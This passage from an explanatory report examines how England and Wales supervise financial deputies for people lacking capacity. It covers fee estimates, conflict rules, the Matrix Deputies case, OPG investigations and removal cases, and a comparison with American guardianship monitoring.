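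The estimate also limits how much she can take before the assessment. A Court of Protection practice direction (2024) caps her interim bills at 75 per cent of the value of the work done or 75 per cent of the estimate, whichever is lower. Suppose Callum's solicitor estimates £12,000 and does £16,000 of work. She can take £9,000 during the year. If the SCCO then approves £14,000, Callum owes her another £5,000. If it approves only £8,000, she must repay him £1,000 within 28 days of the final certificate.

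Both rules give the solicitor a reason to estimate high. With an estimate of £16,000, she could have taken £12,000 during the year and had nothing to explain at the end. The main check on high estimates is the case manager's review, which depends on a member of staff knowing what a case like Callum's should cost. Comparing the estimate with the bill helps with planning because it shows whether the solicitor can predict her fees, but she could predict them accurately and still overcharge Callum every year.

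No published review appears to have examined whether the estimates satisfied the MPs or reduced fees. None of the performance measures in the annual report for 2025 to 2026 covers what professionals charge. The SCCO must know how much it cuts from deputies' bills, so the two offices could probably find out whether the cuts have shrunk since estimates were introduced. But smaller cuts could mean either more modest bills or more lenient assessors.

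Callum cannot easily object to a bill himself. His solicitor may show it to his parents if she thinks this is in his best interests, but they have no automatic right to dispute it. People with a financial interest in his affairs can appeal. The Office of the Public Guardian questions the fee forecast and can alert the SCCO to worrying fees, but it takes no part in the SCCO's decision on the bill and will not try to overturn a costs certificate. The MPs had wanted the Public Guardian to take a stronger role in controlling fees.

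### When the deputy hires her own firm

The most detailed rules on conflicts of interest come from *Re ACC and Others*, which Senior Judge Hilder of the Court of Protection decided in February 2020. According to a summary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, the deputy in two of the three cases was a company belonging to the law firm Irwin Mitchell, and in the third it was a partner in the firm. The deputies asked how far their orders let them spend their clients' money on legal advice and court proceedings.

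The judgment applies to every money deputy, including Helen Bell. The Office of the Public Guardian's guidance *ACC and Others* (January 2026) explains how the agency expects deputies to follow it. A deputy may pay for ordinary legal work that goes with a power she already has. For example, if her order lets her sell a house, she can pay for the conveyancing. She can also get advice on P's tax return, or on employment contracts for carers P employs directly.

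A deputy's authority is more limited in disputes. Suppose Callum owns a flat, his solicitor has authority to let it, and the tenant stops paying rent. She can investigate whether there are grounds for eviction, get a barrister's opinion, send a formal letter and wait for the tenant's response. If she then wants to sue, she needs specific authority from the court. If the case is too urgent to wait for that, she can go ahead and apply afterwards, but if the court refuses, she can't recover the costs from Callum.

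Money deputies also have to stay out of most welfare disputes. A deputy can apply for NHS continuing healthcare, which pays for the care of people with serious health needs, because that is a question of money. If the application is refused, she can prepare a challenge but needs authority before she sends the letter of appeal. She cannot use her general authority to appeal against a young person's education, health and care plan, because the judge treated that as a welfare matter. Families may find this distinction hard to see, since they may regard both as attempts to get the same person looked after.

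The judgment also set the rule that a deputy who wants to use her own firm should get three quotations, and needs the court's approval if the cost is above £2,000 plus VAT. One quotation may come from her firm, but she must choose the provider that is best for P. She can also ask the court for authority in advance.

Suppose Callum's solicitor wants to buy him a bungalow, and her firm quotes £1,700 for the conveyancing while two others quote £1,500 and £1,900. She can choose her own firm if she has a good reason for paying £200 more than the lowest quote, such as the firm's knowledge of his case. If her firm quotes £2,400, she has to apply to the court to use it. The application fee, listed as £371 in July 2025, would add 15 per cent to the cost, so she may well choose another firm. That would be fine for Callum unless the new firm had to spend hours learning about him.

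The fixed limit protects small estates poorly. A £2,000 bill would take 14 per cent of Doreen's savings but about 0.14 per cent of Callum's damages. Comparing quotations also checks only the price of the work, not whether P needs it, and the deputy chooses which competitors to ask. *ACC & Others*, a look back at the ruling by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, reports that practitioners widely accepted the ruling's purpose but felt it was "a rather blunt instrument".

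The OPG's January 2026 guidance applies the conflict rules to any service that P might buy from the deputy's firm, not only legal work. This extension could matter more than the original rule. If the firm had an investment arm that charged 0.5 per cent a year to manage £1 million of Callum's money, he would pay it £5,000 every year, whereas he would pay for the legal work on buying a bungalow only once.

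The agency expects deputies to describe these decisions in their annual reports, including any decision not to get three quotations because doing so would cost more than the job. It also advises people applying to become deputies to ask at the outset for authority to use their own firm, with a limit on the cost. That would spare Callum a later application, but the judge would have to set the limit before anyone knows much about the work.

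### Matrix Deputies

Three directors set up Matrix Deputies Ltd in December 2010 with £3 of share capital. WTLR's law report *The Public Guardian v Matrix Deputies Ltd & anr* (2018) records that no professional body regulated the company's daily work. The company therefore answered only to the court and the Public Guardian. Enfield council in north London referred clients to it until their relationship deteriorated and the council ended the arrangement.

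The Public Guardian asked the court to remove Matrix and two former employees as deputies and to refuse their pending applications. The case concerned 44 people, and eight others died during the proceedings. Much of the evidence came from an investigation that the court ordered in February 2016, which required Enfield, as interim deputy, to find out what Matrix had done with its clients' affairs. Accountants from PwC, the firm that had designed the OPG's original supervision tiers, did the work.

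Matrix did not give them everything they needed. In May 2016 the court granted an order allowing entry to the company's premises, but suspended it on condition that Matrix handed over more data by 22 July, which it did.

Local Government Lawyer's *Deputyships and outsourcing* sets out serious allegations against Matrix. Matrix had allegedly charged more than its orders allowed, or charged regardless of how much work it had done. It had bought expensive services for clients from companies linked to its staff or their relatives, without proper evidence that it had compared suppliers. It had kept all its clients' money in a single account, with no clear record of what belonged to whom, and some figures had not matched the reports it sent to the Public Guardian.

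The single account would have prevented the simplest check on a deputy's report, which is to compare the closing balance with a bank statement in the client's name, as with Helen's report for Arthur. If one account holds the money of 44 people, the bank can confirm only the total, so the deputy could record £5,000 of one client's money as another's without changing the balance. To detect this, a reviewer would need the records for every client at once, but the OPG receives a separate report for each.

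Matrix denied most of the allegations but admitted some accounting discrepancies and one clear breach of duty. It had taken commission from an estate agency on the sale of three clients' properties. The agency charged each client 1.5 per cent of the sale price and passed 0.5 per cent to Matrix. On a £300,000 house, the client would have paid £4,500, of which Matrix would have received £1,500. The commission gave Matrix an incentive to choose that agency and, more seriously, to sell clients' properties in the first place.

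Matrix agreed to give up its deputyships after 20 months of litigation, days before the final hearing. Because there was no trial, Judge Hilder could not make findings of fact on the disputed allegations. In July 2017 she held that Matrix was not suitable to act for any of the people concerned, taking into account the seriousness of the allegations, the company's decision not to contest them and its limited admissions.

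The judge also sent her judgment to the Department for Work and Pensions, because Matrix was still collecting benefits for some people as their appointee, a role that the department controls and the court had no power to end. Van Overdijk and Line (2017), the Public Guardian's barristers, note in *Court of Protection removes professional deputy firm following breaches of duty* that she considered Matrix's handling of deputyship money relevant to that role too.

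Matrix had to pay Enfield's costs, which Local Government Lawyer puts at £250,000, or about £5,700 for each of the 44 people. The judge awarded costs on the indemnity basis, which gives the winner the benefit of the doubt about whether an expense was reasonable. The Public Guardian and Matrix had agreed to pay their own costs, so the OPG had to pay for its part in the case even though it won.

### Getting the clients' money back

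Wrigleys' *Matrix Round 2* (2019) recounts that Enfield became the new deputy in most of the cases and asked the court to call in Matrix's security bonds. Matrix denied liability. In the 2017 case about a student's college accommodation, another judge had refused to call in a bond for a council that said it was owed charges.

Judge Hilder held in 2018 that neither that case nor an earlier one had considered an application against a former deputy who disputed liability. She set out a procedure that does not require anyone to win a separate case first. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *London Borough of Enfield v Matrix Deputies Limited* (2018), the new deputy should give the former deputy a report on the loss, with evidence, and the former deputy can reply in writing. A judge then decides on the balance of probabilities, without a full trial, and sets the amount the insurer must pay. The insurer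 has to sue the former deputy separately to get its money back.

This should remove most of the delay when money is missing. It may work less well when the complaint is carelessness, such as poor investment, because a judge can't easily decide in a short hearing whether a bad result came from a bad decision. 39 Essex Chambers raise that difficulty and ask what would happen if a civil court later found that P had lost nothing. They also doubt whether the former deputy can reopen the question, since under the bonds the insurer guarantees whatever loss the Court of Protection determines.

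The judge also decided what Matrix had been entitled to charge. If an order simply allows fixed costs, a deputy who is not a solicitor should start from the lower rate for public authorities. Permission to charge the higher rate for some clients does not extend to the rest. If the order does not authorise an assessment, a deputy who gets a bill assessed cannot charge the assessed amount, even though the SCCO has approved it. For small estates, a deputy needs fresh permission from the court before seeking an assessment, even if the original order allowed one.

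The Office of the Public Guardian's *Fixed costs and remuneration of professional and public authority court appointed deputies* follows this ruling and tells deputies who have had an unauthorised assessment to apply to the court. A costs certificate therefore doesn't prove that the deputy was allowed to charge the money, so somebody has to check it against the order.

### A company without a regulator

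Eight years after Matrix gave up its deputyships, Judge Hilder decided in *Enable & Thrive Ltd v The Public Guardian* (2026) that an unregulated company could be a suitable deputy. Enable & Thrive is a trust corporation, a company that the law allows to act as a trustee. New Law Journal's *Policing the safeguards when appointing trust corporations* (2026) points out that such companies have a practical advantage over human deputies because they never fall sick or retire.

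The court divides trust corporations into three categories. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates category 1 companies themselves. It regulates people within category 2 companies but not the companies, and it does not oversee category 3 companies. Enable & Thrive was in category 3, although one of its directors was a practising solicitor with personal duties to the SRA. The judge had already warned in a 2018 ruling on 36 people's cases, reported in Law Journals' *Re Various Incapacitated Persons*, that she would treat unregulated companies with caution.

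39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) quotes at length Judge Hilder's explanation of why a trust corporation needs a regulator when the court routinely appoints relatives whom nobody regulates. A relative usually knows P, works unpaid and has one or very few clients, whereas a trust corporation is likely to be a stranger, charges fees and may seek many appointments, so the combined risk is large. Regulation usually takes effect only after something has gone wrong, but the threat of a penalty can make a deputy more careful beforehand.

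The SRA could act against the solicitor at Enable & Thrive, but not against the other director, the staff or the company. Clients could not claim on the solicitors' compensation fund, or complain about the company to the SRA or the Legal Ombudsman. The judge thought these gaps were tolerable because payments from the fund were discretionary, clients would still have a bond, and a complaints service does little to prevent harm. She also wanted a reasonable range of affordable deputies for people with different estates.

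She therefore allowed the company to seek appointments for as long as it has a regulated solicitor among its directors. In each application it must undertake to:

- remain a trust corporation, and tell the Public Guardian at once if that changes
- meet the OPG's standards for professional deputies
- name its solicitor directors, and list nobody else on the client accounts it uses as deputy
- tell the Public Guardian if those arrangements change
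- keep suitable insurance

One of the named solicitors must sign the declaration. When setting the bond, the court should also consider the weaker regulation and the company's insurance. The judge thought the company should normally receive fixed costs at the solicitor's rate. This is more generous than the starting point she gave for companies like Matrix, but it spares clients the cost of a detailed assessment.

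The account rule deals with the most dangerous part of the Matrix allegations. If only a solicitor is on the account, the person answerable for it is someone whose career depends on the SRA. But she would still need to keep proper records for each client, and the undertakings cannot stop a company from buying overpriced services from its associates. The duty to report changes also has a weak point. If the solicitor resigned after a quarrel over money, the OPG would depend on her or the remaining directors to report it.

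### The new panel

The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) has a panel of deputies who take especially complex cases and cases that no other suitable person will accept. The last panel had 52 members, and its ten-year term ended on 31 December 2025. A new panel of 127 members took over the next day. The OPG reports better coverage across England and Wales, particularly in Wales and the north east of England.

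Panel members accept terms that other professionals do not. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Panel Deputy Commitment* (2025) requires them to be able to take on extra cases at short notice and to tell the agency if anyone refers them to a disciplinary tribunal. They may not refuse a case just because the estate is small, and the OPG does not expect them to ask to be discharged when the money runs low. This gives someone like Doreen a better chance of finding a deputy for £966 a year. The agency also asks members what proportion of their cases are on fixed costs, which should show whether a few of them are doing most of the poorly paid work.

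A committee within the OPG reviews the panel's membership and can suspend or remove a deputy. A suspended deputy gets no new panel cases. Deputies who are suspended or removed must still serve their existing clients until those cases end or the court orders otherwise. If Callum's solicitor were on the panel and the committee removed her, for example, she would still control his £1.4 million.

The OPG has to go to court to remove a deputy from her existing cases. When a deputy had many clients, it used to file all the applications together, but in 2025 to 2026 it began filing a few test cases first and the rest after the court had heard them. This saves the work of arguing the same point in every case. But if a solicitor had 80 clients and the OPG chose five for the test cases, she could remain deputy for the other 75 until the judge had decided those five, unless the OPG asked for urgent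 orders to protect them.

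## What happens when a deputy fails?

The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) may discover a problem through its own supervision, for example when a report is late or a visitor finds a cold house. It also relies on complaints. According to the government's page *Report a concern about an attorney, deputy or guardian*, the OPG accepts them from anyone, including P, relatives, bank staff and members of the public. It does not tell the deputy who complained.

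### From complaint to investigation

Suppose Joan, who lives next door to Arthur Bell, notices in February that he wears his coat indoors and that Helen, his daughter and deputy, has a new car. Joan reports this to the OPG on 1 March. She has no evidence about Arthur's money, because his bank would not show her his statements. That might once have stopped her, because the OPG used to ask for a lot of information before it would investigate.

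Under the Office of the Public Guardian's *How we do investigations at OPG* (2019), Joan only has to give enough detail for staff to confirm that Arthur has a deputy. Her complaint must be about what Helen did as Arthur's deputy, not about a third party such as a care agency. Joan must also believe that Arthur lacked the capacity to make the decision himself, or that someone coerced him.

Staff first assess whether Arthur is at risk. In 2025 to 2026 they completed 97 per cent of such assessments within two working days, a figure that covers concerns about both attorneys and deputies. If he needs help quickly, they can alert the council or the police without first proving that anyone has abused him.

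If the OPG takes the case, an investigator usually asks Helen for an explanation, bank statements and receipts, and asks social services what they know about Arthur. A Court of Protection visitor may also see him. According to the OPG's *How we deal with safeguarding concerns*, the agency can then close the case, tell Helen to fix specific problems, or apply to the court. If Helen bought the car with her own money and hadn't noticed the broken boiler, the investigator could tell her to have it mended and check that she did. In a more serious case, the court can freeze Arthur's accounts, order Helen to hand over information or, as a last resort, remove her as deputy.

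Joan may never learn the outcome, because the OPG protects Arthur's privacy. This is reasonable, but if he is still wearing his coat indoors next winter, she won't know whether the OPG has already looked into it.

### A growing queue

The OPG's investigation figures combine attorneys and deputies. The last row of the table also includes court applications that came from supervision.

| Attorneys and deputies combined | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 |
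|---|---|---|
| Concerns received | 11,266 | 13,183 |
| Accepted for investigation | 3,823 | 3,645 |
| Investigations closed | 2,959 | 2,982 |
| Investigations open at year end | 2,566 | 3,224 |
| Average time to finish (target 70) | 138 working days | 198 working days |
| Ended in court action | 11% | 13% |
| Ended in another remedy, such as revised accounts | 5% | 5% |
| Needed no further action | 84% | 82% |
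| Supervision and investigation applications to court | 509 | 431 |

If Joan's complaint took the average time, the investigation would end in December, when Arthur's house could be cold again. The average covers only finished investigations. In 2025 to 2026, staff accepted about 660 more cases about attorneys and deputies than they closed. If they kept closing cases at that year's rate, they would need about 13 months to clear the 3,224 open cases even if no new ones arrived, so the average may rise further as they close the older ones.

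The Office of the Public Guardian has hired more investigators and is tightening its criteria for opening an investigation, so that staff can concentrate on serious cases. These changes should shorten the queue, but the tighter criteria could exclude serious cases that look minor at first. Joan's report about a coat and a car could easily be one of them.

Nearly three-quarters of the concerns about attorneys and deputies in 2025 to 2026 did not lead to investigations, but this doesn't mean they were groundless. The Today's Wills and Probate article *OPG appeals for wills and probate lawyers to report suspicious attorneys online* reports that only around a third of the previous year's concerns fell within the agency's legal powers. Staff direct people with other complaints to services that may be able to help.

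The 82 per cent figure includes investigations of attorneys and deputies where staff found no evidence of a problem and others where the investigation itself solved one, so it does not mean that four in five were false alarms. In one case, attorneys had fallen behind with care home fees because they could not decide whether to sell the house. The OPG and the council helped them arrange to defer the payments, and the home withdrew its eviction notice.

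The share of investigations that lead to court was higher ten years ago. In 2015/16, according to LAG, 876 investigations of attorneys and deputies led to 151 court applications, or 17 per cent. None of these figures measures how often deputies fail. Attorneys far outnumber deputies, so most investigations probably concern attorneys, but the OPG does not give separate figures.

### Two grounds for removal

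Under section 16 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the court can remove a deputy for either contravening the authority it gave or acting against P's best interests. Helen might exceed her order by making a large gift to a grandchild whom Arthur had always helped, even though the gift could be in Arthur's best interests. Or she might follow the order exactly but act against his best interests by leaving him in a cold house.

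Senior Judge Lush relied on this distinction in *Re CJ*, a March 2015 case described in Wrigleys' *How not to make friends with the Public Guardian* (2015). CJ had brain damage after a heart attack and a stroke, and had received £300,000 because of a delay in resuscitating her. Her deputy was MP, her partner of 25 years, who still ran the kennels and cattery they had once run together.

MP sent in no accounts between 2011 and 2014, and still sent none when the court directed him to. He left supervision fees unpaid and insisted that his order covered only the £300,000, not the rest of CJ's affairs. When a visitor came, MP refused to let him see CJ. He then sent the OPG a bill for £1,675.09, mostly for ten days of his own labour at £150 a day, and the rest for postage, a microphone to record phone calls and a camcorder to film future visits.

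The judge found MP "faintly endearing" and was "absolutely certain" that he had not taken any of CJ's money dishonestly. But when MP applied to be her deputy, he had promised to follow the court's directions and the Public Guardian's reasonable requests. He had contravened his authority by refusing to comply, so the judge removed him and invited a panel deputy to take over. The judge thought that ignoring the refusal would undermine the OPG's work and the court's duty under international human rights law to provide effective safeguards.

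This reasoning seems hard on CJ. She lost an unpaid deputy who knew her well and gained a professional who would charge her, partly so that other deputies would take supervision seriously. But MP's defiance could have harmed her too. He was saving the £300,000 in the hope that stem cell treatment would become available, and nobody independent could check whether she needed the money now. The judge asked the panel deputy to consider that question.

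He also called the two grounds "mutually exclusive", but "independent" would have been more accurate, because a deputy can fail on both. He found that two sisters had done so in *Re AFR*, a Court of Protection case decided in November 2015.

Alison and Sarah were deputies for their father, Alan, who was 87 and had dementia. Their first yearly report caused no concern, but in the second they mentioned loans to themselves. When the OPG asked for details, Sarah said she had borrowed £10,604, more than half of it for her divorce. Bank statements showed that she had also used her father's debit card to pay £1,020 to two pubs. In their third report, the sisters claimed £5,400 for taxis to his care home two or three times a week, but the home's manager told the OPG by phone that they had visited three times in the past year.

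Sarah did not respond to the court application. Alison said she had repaid her own loans, but she produced no bank statements to prove it. She offered to continue as deputy alongside an accountant. The judge removed both sisters less than six months after the OPG applied, and appointed a solicitor. The yearly report worked well here only because the sisters had written the loans down.

### A mother who mixed the money

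*The Public Guardian v JO* (2025), a Court of Protection case, shows how a well-meaning relative can fail as a deputy. In June 2014, JO became deputy for the money and property of her daughter, AECO, who has Rett syndrome, a genetic disorder, and several mental and physical disabilities. JO and her son had always provided much of AECO's care.

The Public Guardian applied to remove JO in August 2023. Less than seven weeks later, a judge suspended her and put a panel deputy in charge temporarily. Judge Cronin heard the full case in February 2025. JO had no lawyer, but she had written three long statements opposing her removal, and she answered the judge's questions about the Public Guardian's six complaints.

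| Complaint | Public Guardian's case | JO's answer | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Reports for 2018 to 2021 were late, two by more than a year | Accepted this | Upheld |
| Fees | She did not pay the fees for 2021 to 2023 on time | Thought AECO's benefits meant she did not have to pay, but accepted that she had not paid as required | Upheld |
| Mixed money | She ran AECO's money through her own account | Her bank did not know what a deputy account was; she "got into a muddle" | Upheld |
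| AECO's home | She and her son had stayed there for long periods since early 2020 without contributing | They came to help in lockdown, then could not live at home because of building work; she probably owed about £10,000 | Upheld |
| Payments | Large sums appeared to have gone to her and her son | None recorded | No finding |
| Cooperation | She did not give the OPG or the interim deputy the information they wanted | Accepted that she had ignored reminders about reports, fees and the account | Upheld |

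The judge did not have all the bank statements and thought it disproportionate to spend court time on the ones she had. She expected someone to examine the payments later. Some may have been legitimate, because JO earned a wage as AECO's carer, which came from public money meant for AECO's care. JO had also taken out a loan for the deposit on AECO's home, which AECO part owned and part rented. The building work at JO's house was for a lift and an accessible bathroom so that AECO could visit. But JO agreed that nobody could now tell whose money was whose.

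AECO had still lost money. The interim deputy found that AECO's income exceeded her spending every month, but there was no record of earlier surpluses and no savings from them. The judge added that having JO and her son living in the property had raised its running costs, may have reduced AECO's housing benefit and was probably a breach of AECO's tenancy. She concluded that removing JO was in AECO's best interests. The court prefers to appoint a relative who is able and willing, but no other relative was available, so she made the panel deputy's appointment permanent.

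JO's failures were clear, but the OPG was slow to act on them. In August 2014 it told her to open a separate account for AECO, and in October 2017 it reminded her. In October 2019 a visitor warned her that she could lose the deputyship without one. The OPG then waited almost four years before applying to remove her. The judge attributed the delay in discovering JO's failures to her late reports, but the OPG had known for years that AECO had no separate account.

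One reason may be that the OPG is careful about which cases it brings. In 2025 to 2026, 99 per cent of its applications met its own test of soundness, which is that the court does not reject the application or order the OPG to pay costs. This figure again counts attorneys and deputies together. It is reassuring for anyone the OPG takes to court, but it may also mean that the OPG waits too long for evidence while P goes on losing money.

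### Removing a deputy without deciding who was at fault

JO had admitted enough for the judge to remove her without ruling on the payments. In other cases, a court may replace a deputy without finding that the deputy did anything wrong.

*CL v Swansea Bay University Health Board* made the legal basis for this clearer in 2024. According to Local Government Lawyer, CL had been welfare deputy for her disabled son, who was 22 by the time of her appeal and had lived with her until July 2021. Kitzinger (2024), who reports on the Court of Protection for a project that promotes open justice, went to the original hearing expecting the judge to investigate allegations against CL, but legal argument took up most of it.

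The judge discharged CL, who argued on appeal that the court could remove a deputy only on the two grounds in section 16. Under the Act, the court may "in particular" remove a deputy on those grounds, and it may separately vary or discharge any of its orders. Mrs Justice Theis held that the court's power was wider than the two grounds. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Revoking a deputyship* lists situations in which she accepted that the court might need this wider power: P regains capacity, the deputy falls ill, the two no longer get on, or a more suitable deputy becomes available.

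*Decision to remove a professional deputy (without a fact-finding hearing)* (Kitzinger, September 2025) describes a hearing that resulted from a breakdown of this kind. P was a young man with a brain injury from childhood and several hundred thousand pounds in compensation. He had already had three deputies, including his sister, when the court appointed Ms H, a professional, in August 2021. His family said Ms H ignored him and had never met him. She said they refused to meet her and would not tell her what he contributed to household bills. When P wanted to go on holiday to Egypt, she did not release the money, and his brother paid.

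At the hearing in August 2025, District Judge Clarke estimated that establishing what had happened would take three or four days. P's sister and Ms H thought this was too long. P's brother at first wanted this done but changed his mind. The judge therefore made no findings about how Ms H had behaved, but decided that her deputyship had "reached the end of the road" and that another panel deputy should take over.

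P had asked for his sister, who would have served unpaid. The judge refused to appoint her, partly because she had ignored the court's directions and seemed unlikely to put a deputy's obligations ahead of the family's wishes. The judge also ordered the new deputy to draw up an agreement with P and his family about how they would communicate, make decisions and settle disputes.

Avoiding a long hearing probably saved P money, but it left open whether Ms H had neglected him. If she had, a finding against her might have benefited her other clients. But if she had done her job properly, the family had got rid of her by refusing to speak to her. The judge recognised that danger and cited *Kambli v The Public Guardian* as a warning that changing deputies can appear to reward bad behaviour. If P's relationship with his fifth deputy also breaks down, another judge will have to decide whether to appoint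 a sixth without knowing what went wrong with Ms H.

### Settling before court

In 2025 to 2026 the Office of the Public Guardian began trying to reach agreement before going to court. In suitable cases, its lawyers write to the attorney or deputy to explain the OPG's concerns and what it wants to happen. They may offer a draft consent order, which a judge can approve if both sides agree. Helen's order might have her step down, hand over her records and let a solicitor take over.

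The OPG filed 161 applications under this procedure, for attorneys and deputies combined. In another 33 cases it no longer needed to apply, sometimes because an attorney had stepped down. Attorneys can do that without a court order, but Helen is a deputy, so only the court can end her appointment.

Cases settled by consent took an average of 72 working days to reach a final order, compared with 161 for cases that did not go through the new procedure. Both averages again combine attorneys and deputies. They start when investigation or supervision staff sign off the case, so they don't include the investigation. If Joan's complaint about Helen took the average time at each stage, it would reach a final order in about 13 months by consent, or about 17 months otherwise.

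The cases that settle may simply be the easier ones. Suppose that 40 out of every 100 people facing removal would have given in quickly anyway. Under the old procedure, their cases would have taken 80 working days and the other 60 would have taken 161. If early contact cuts the easy cases to 72 days and the others still take 161, the easy cases will finish 89 days sooner than the others, but the new procedure will have saved only eight days in each.

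Comparing the average for all cases before and after the change would be a better test, but the OPG does not give the previous year's average. It reports that its lawyers took an average of 38 working days to file an application, down from 46, and partly credits the new procedure. It also says that cases could previously take 12 to 18 months to get through the court. That is much longer than 161 working days, which is less than eight months, so the longer estimate may describe only the most contested cases.

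Even if it saves little time, a settlement can spare P's family a hearing and get a new deputy in place sooner. But Helen might agree to step down while denying that she took the £600 meant for the boiler. Unless the order deals with the money, her successor will have to pursue it.

### Recovering the money

After a deputy leaves, the OPG generally has no power to investigate what they did. Under *SD8*, the OPG's safeguarding policy, the new deputy normally does this, and the court can order them to. In Alan's case, the Public Guardian wanted his daughters to account to the solicitor for everything since March 2012, and wanted the solicitor to decide whether to ask the court to call in their £90,000 bond.

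A professional deputy charges for this work. Alison's husband complained that the solicitor would cost £225 an hour when Alan had only enough left for perhaps another year of care fees. His wife's conduct had made a replacement necessary, but his concern about the cost was reasonable. At that rate, three hours' work would cost more than the £600 to be recovered for Arthur. AECO's new deputy had JO's admission that she probably owed about £10,000, but would have to trace the other payments through an account that mixed both women's money.

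If P dies, the deputyship ends and P's personal representatives take over any inquiry. The OPG can still demand a final report from the deputy and, if it is unsatisfactory, apply to call in the bond.

### Referral to the police

The OPG tells the police if it thinks a deputy has committed a crime such as theft or fraud. It is also an offence under the Mental Capacity Act for a deputy to ill-treat or wilfully neglect P. Whether to involve the police is not always clear, so the OPG's compliance manager decides, taking legal advice if necessary. The OPG can also report a solicitor to their regulator, or refer a deputy to the Disclosure and Barring Service, which can bar people from working with children or vulnerable adults.

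There appear to be no published figures on how many deputies the OPG refers to the police or how many the courts convict. In 2019 a reader of the OPG's blog asked how many of its 2,883 investigations of attorneys and deputies in 2018/19 had led to police referrals and how many to convictions. An official replied that a referral was not appropriate in most cases, but gave no numbers.

The City of London Police counted 3,812 reports of fraud by abuse of position in 2025/26, according to Dementia Community's *People with dementia amongst those targeted in £93m fraud losses*. Older and vulnerable people lost £93.8 million, and 337 of the reports mentioned dementia. But the offence also covers relatives, friends, carers and attorneys who exploit someone's trust, and the figures do not show how many suspects were deputies.

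## Does one national agency supervise better than American courts do?

In the United States, the court that appoints someone to manage an adult's affairs usually supervises the appointee too. England had a similar arrangement until 2007. No study appears to have compared results under the two systems, but England's record before 2007 and audits in Texas and Minnesota provide some evidence on whether a separate agency supervises better.

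### The usual American arrangement

Each American state has its own guardianship law. In many states a guardian decides personal matters, such as where somebody lives, and a conservator manages money, though Texas calls both guardians. A local court decides whether an adult needs one, chooses the person and then reviews that person's yearly reports. The *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, 2025) require the court to set up a system for monitoring conservators. The court may send a visitor to interview the conservator or the person whose money it is, and it must issue an order if a yearly report is more than 60 days late.

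Courts vary a great deal in how much of this they do. *Adult Guardianship Monitoring* (Robinson, Trescher and Hamilton, 2021) reports a survey of 542 guardians, judges, court staff and others in late 2020. About four-fifths said their court required yearly accounts, but one in six did not know who was responsible for reviewing reports. Visits after the appointment were uncommon. The researchers recruited people through mailing lists, so the sample does not represent the country, and they thought better-run courts were probably more likely to reply. Even so, *Effective Monitoring of Guardianship and Conservatorship Cases* (Robinson, Hurme and Cobb, 2022) reports that only 20 per cent of the judges and court administrators said they had enough resources for monitoring.

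| Function | England and Wales | Usual American arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Court of Protection | Local court, under state law |
| Standards of conduct | One national set, from the OPG | Vary by state; Minnesota has few |
| Review of reports | OPG staff | The same court's staff, or a county clerk's; state auditors in some places |
| Visits after appointment | OPG sends visitors, including to new lay deputies | Uncommon |
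| Security | Court sets the bond | Court sets the bond and may waive it |
| Complaints | OPG | The court, ombudsmen or adult protection services |
| Removal | Court, usually after the OPG applies | The court that supervises |
| Funding | Fees, mostly from the people the OPG serves | Mainly court budgets, with some grants |
| Statistics | Yearly national figures | No reliable national count |

Minnesota's courts estimated that 30,400 adults had private guardians in August 2024, but they could not produce a reliable list of them, according to the state Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025). In the 62 case files the auditors read, guardians had sent in 74 of 260 yearly reports on time, or 28 per cent, and in half the cases no report was on time. One report was 785 days late. Some guardians described the person's condition only as "happy" or wrote that there were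 no changes.

The judges who run the state's courts dispute the deadline. They count a report as on time if it arrives within 30 days of the anniversary of the guardian's appointment, which would raise the on-time share to 55 per cent. They also point out that most of the files predate June 2023, when each judicial district set up a central team to review reports. Both points are fair, but an on-time share of 55 per cent is still poor.

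### What an agency can see

The best argument for an agency is that someone has to look for problems, and judges are badly placed to do it. Minnesota's chief justice and court administrator told the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor that "judges are not investigators and must remain neutral". Judges decide cases on the evidence the parties present. That works in a contract dispute, where each side will point out what the other did wrong, but much less well for someone like Arthur Bell, who has Alzheimer's disease and might have to bring a case against his own daughter.

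An agency can also employ people who do little besides supervise. In Minnesota, 242 judges and referees presided over at least one adult guardianship hearing between January 2023 and May 2024. The courts estimated that guardianship and conservatorship together needed the equivalent of 4.5 full-time judicial officers. Split equally among the 242, that work would come to about four days a year each. Some told the auditors that they did not always know how to carry out key tasks.

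National standards matter for a similar reason. Minnesota law does not say how often a guardian must speak to the person under guardianship. A court employee described cases where guardians had gone months without doing so, and the judge said nothing could be done because the law did not require it. In England, a deputy who never visits breaches the Deputy Standards, though the OPG doesn't always notice.

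When a deputy has many clients, the OPG can use its single register to connect a complaint in Leeds with a late report in Cardiff. In Minnesota, court papers sometimes name only a guardianship company, not the person there who makes the decisions. When one court removes a guardian, he has a legal duty to tell the other courts that appointed him, so those courts rely on someone a judge has just found unfit to report his own removal.

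Complaints about guardians also go to several different bodies. Two ombudsman offices, county adult protection services and the courts' own complaints scheme may all investigate the same guardian, and they have no established way to share their findings. The law generally bars the ombudsmen from passing complaints to the court administrators. If a county confirms that a guardian has abused someone, the judge may not learn of it until the guardian's next background check, which could be five years away.

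Courts can solve some of these problems without an agency. According to Robinson and colleagues, Pennsylvania has a tracking system that alerts every court using a guardian when one court finds wrongdoing by that guardian. This gives judges much of what the OPG gets from its register without moving any staff out of the courts.

### What a judge can do

Courts have the advantage of being able to act on what they find. When a report is missing, an American judge can order the guardian to come and explain, hold him in contempt, issue a warrant if he does not appear, and remove him. The OPG has to persuade a court to act. In JO's case, it applied to remove her almost four years after a visitor warned her about mixing her daughter's money with her own. An American judge with the visitor's report could have ordered JO to court within weeks.

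She might not have done so. The Minnesota auditors concluded that guardians who failed in their duties faced few consequences. Judges there are understandably reluctant to remove a guardian when nobody else is available, whereas an English judge can appoint a panel deputy. Courts can also be slow even when they have direct power to act. The Texas Office of Court Administration's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report* for 2022 includes a case in which a request for a new guardian had waited three years while the woman who needed one lived in her car.

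Local knowledge is harder to assess. Asked recently how the court would learn of a problem with a protected person, one judge answered, "It's a small town, I'd hear." A judge may well hear that a guardian has bought a boat, but is less likely to hear of a problem with someone who never leaves a nursing home. In another Texas case, two guardians had not visited the person in 31 years, and said so in yearly reports that the court approved. A judge in a small town may also know the guardian socially, which makes it harder to ask awkward questions.

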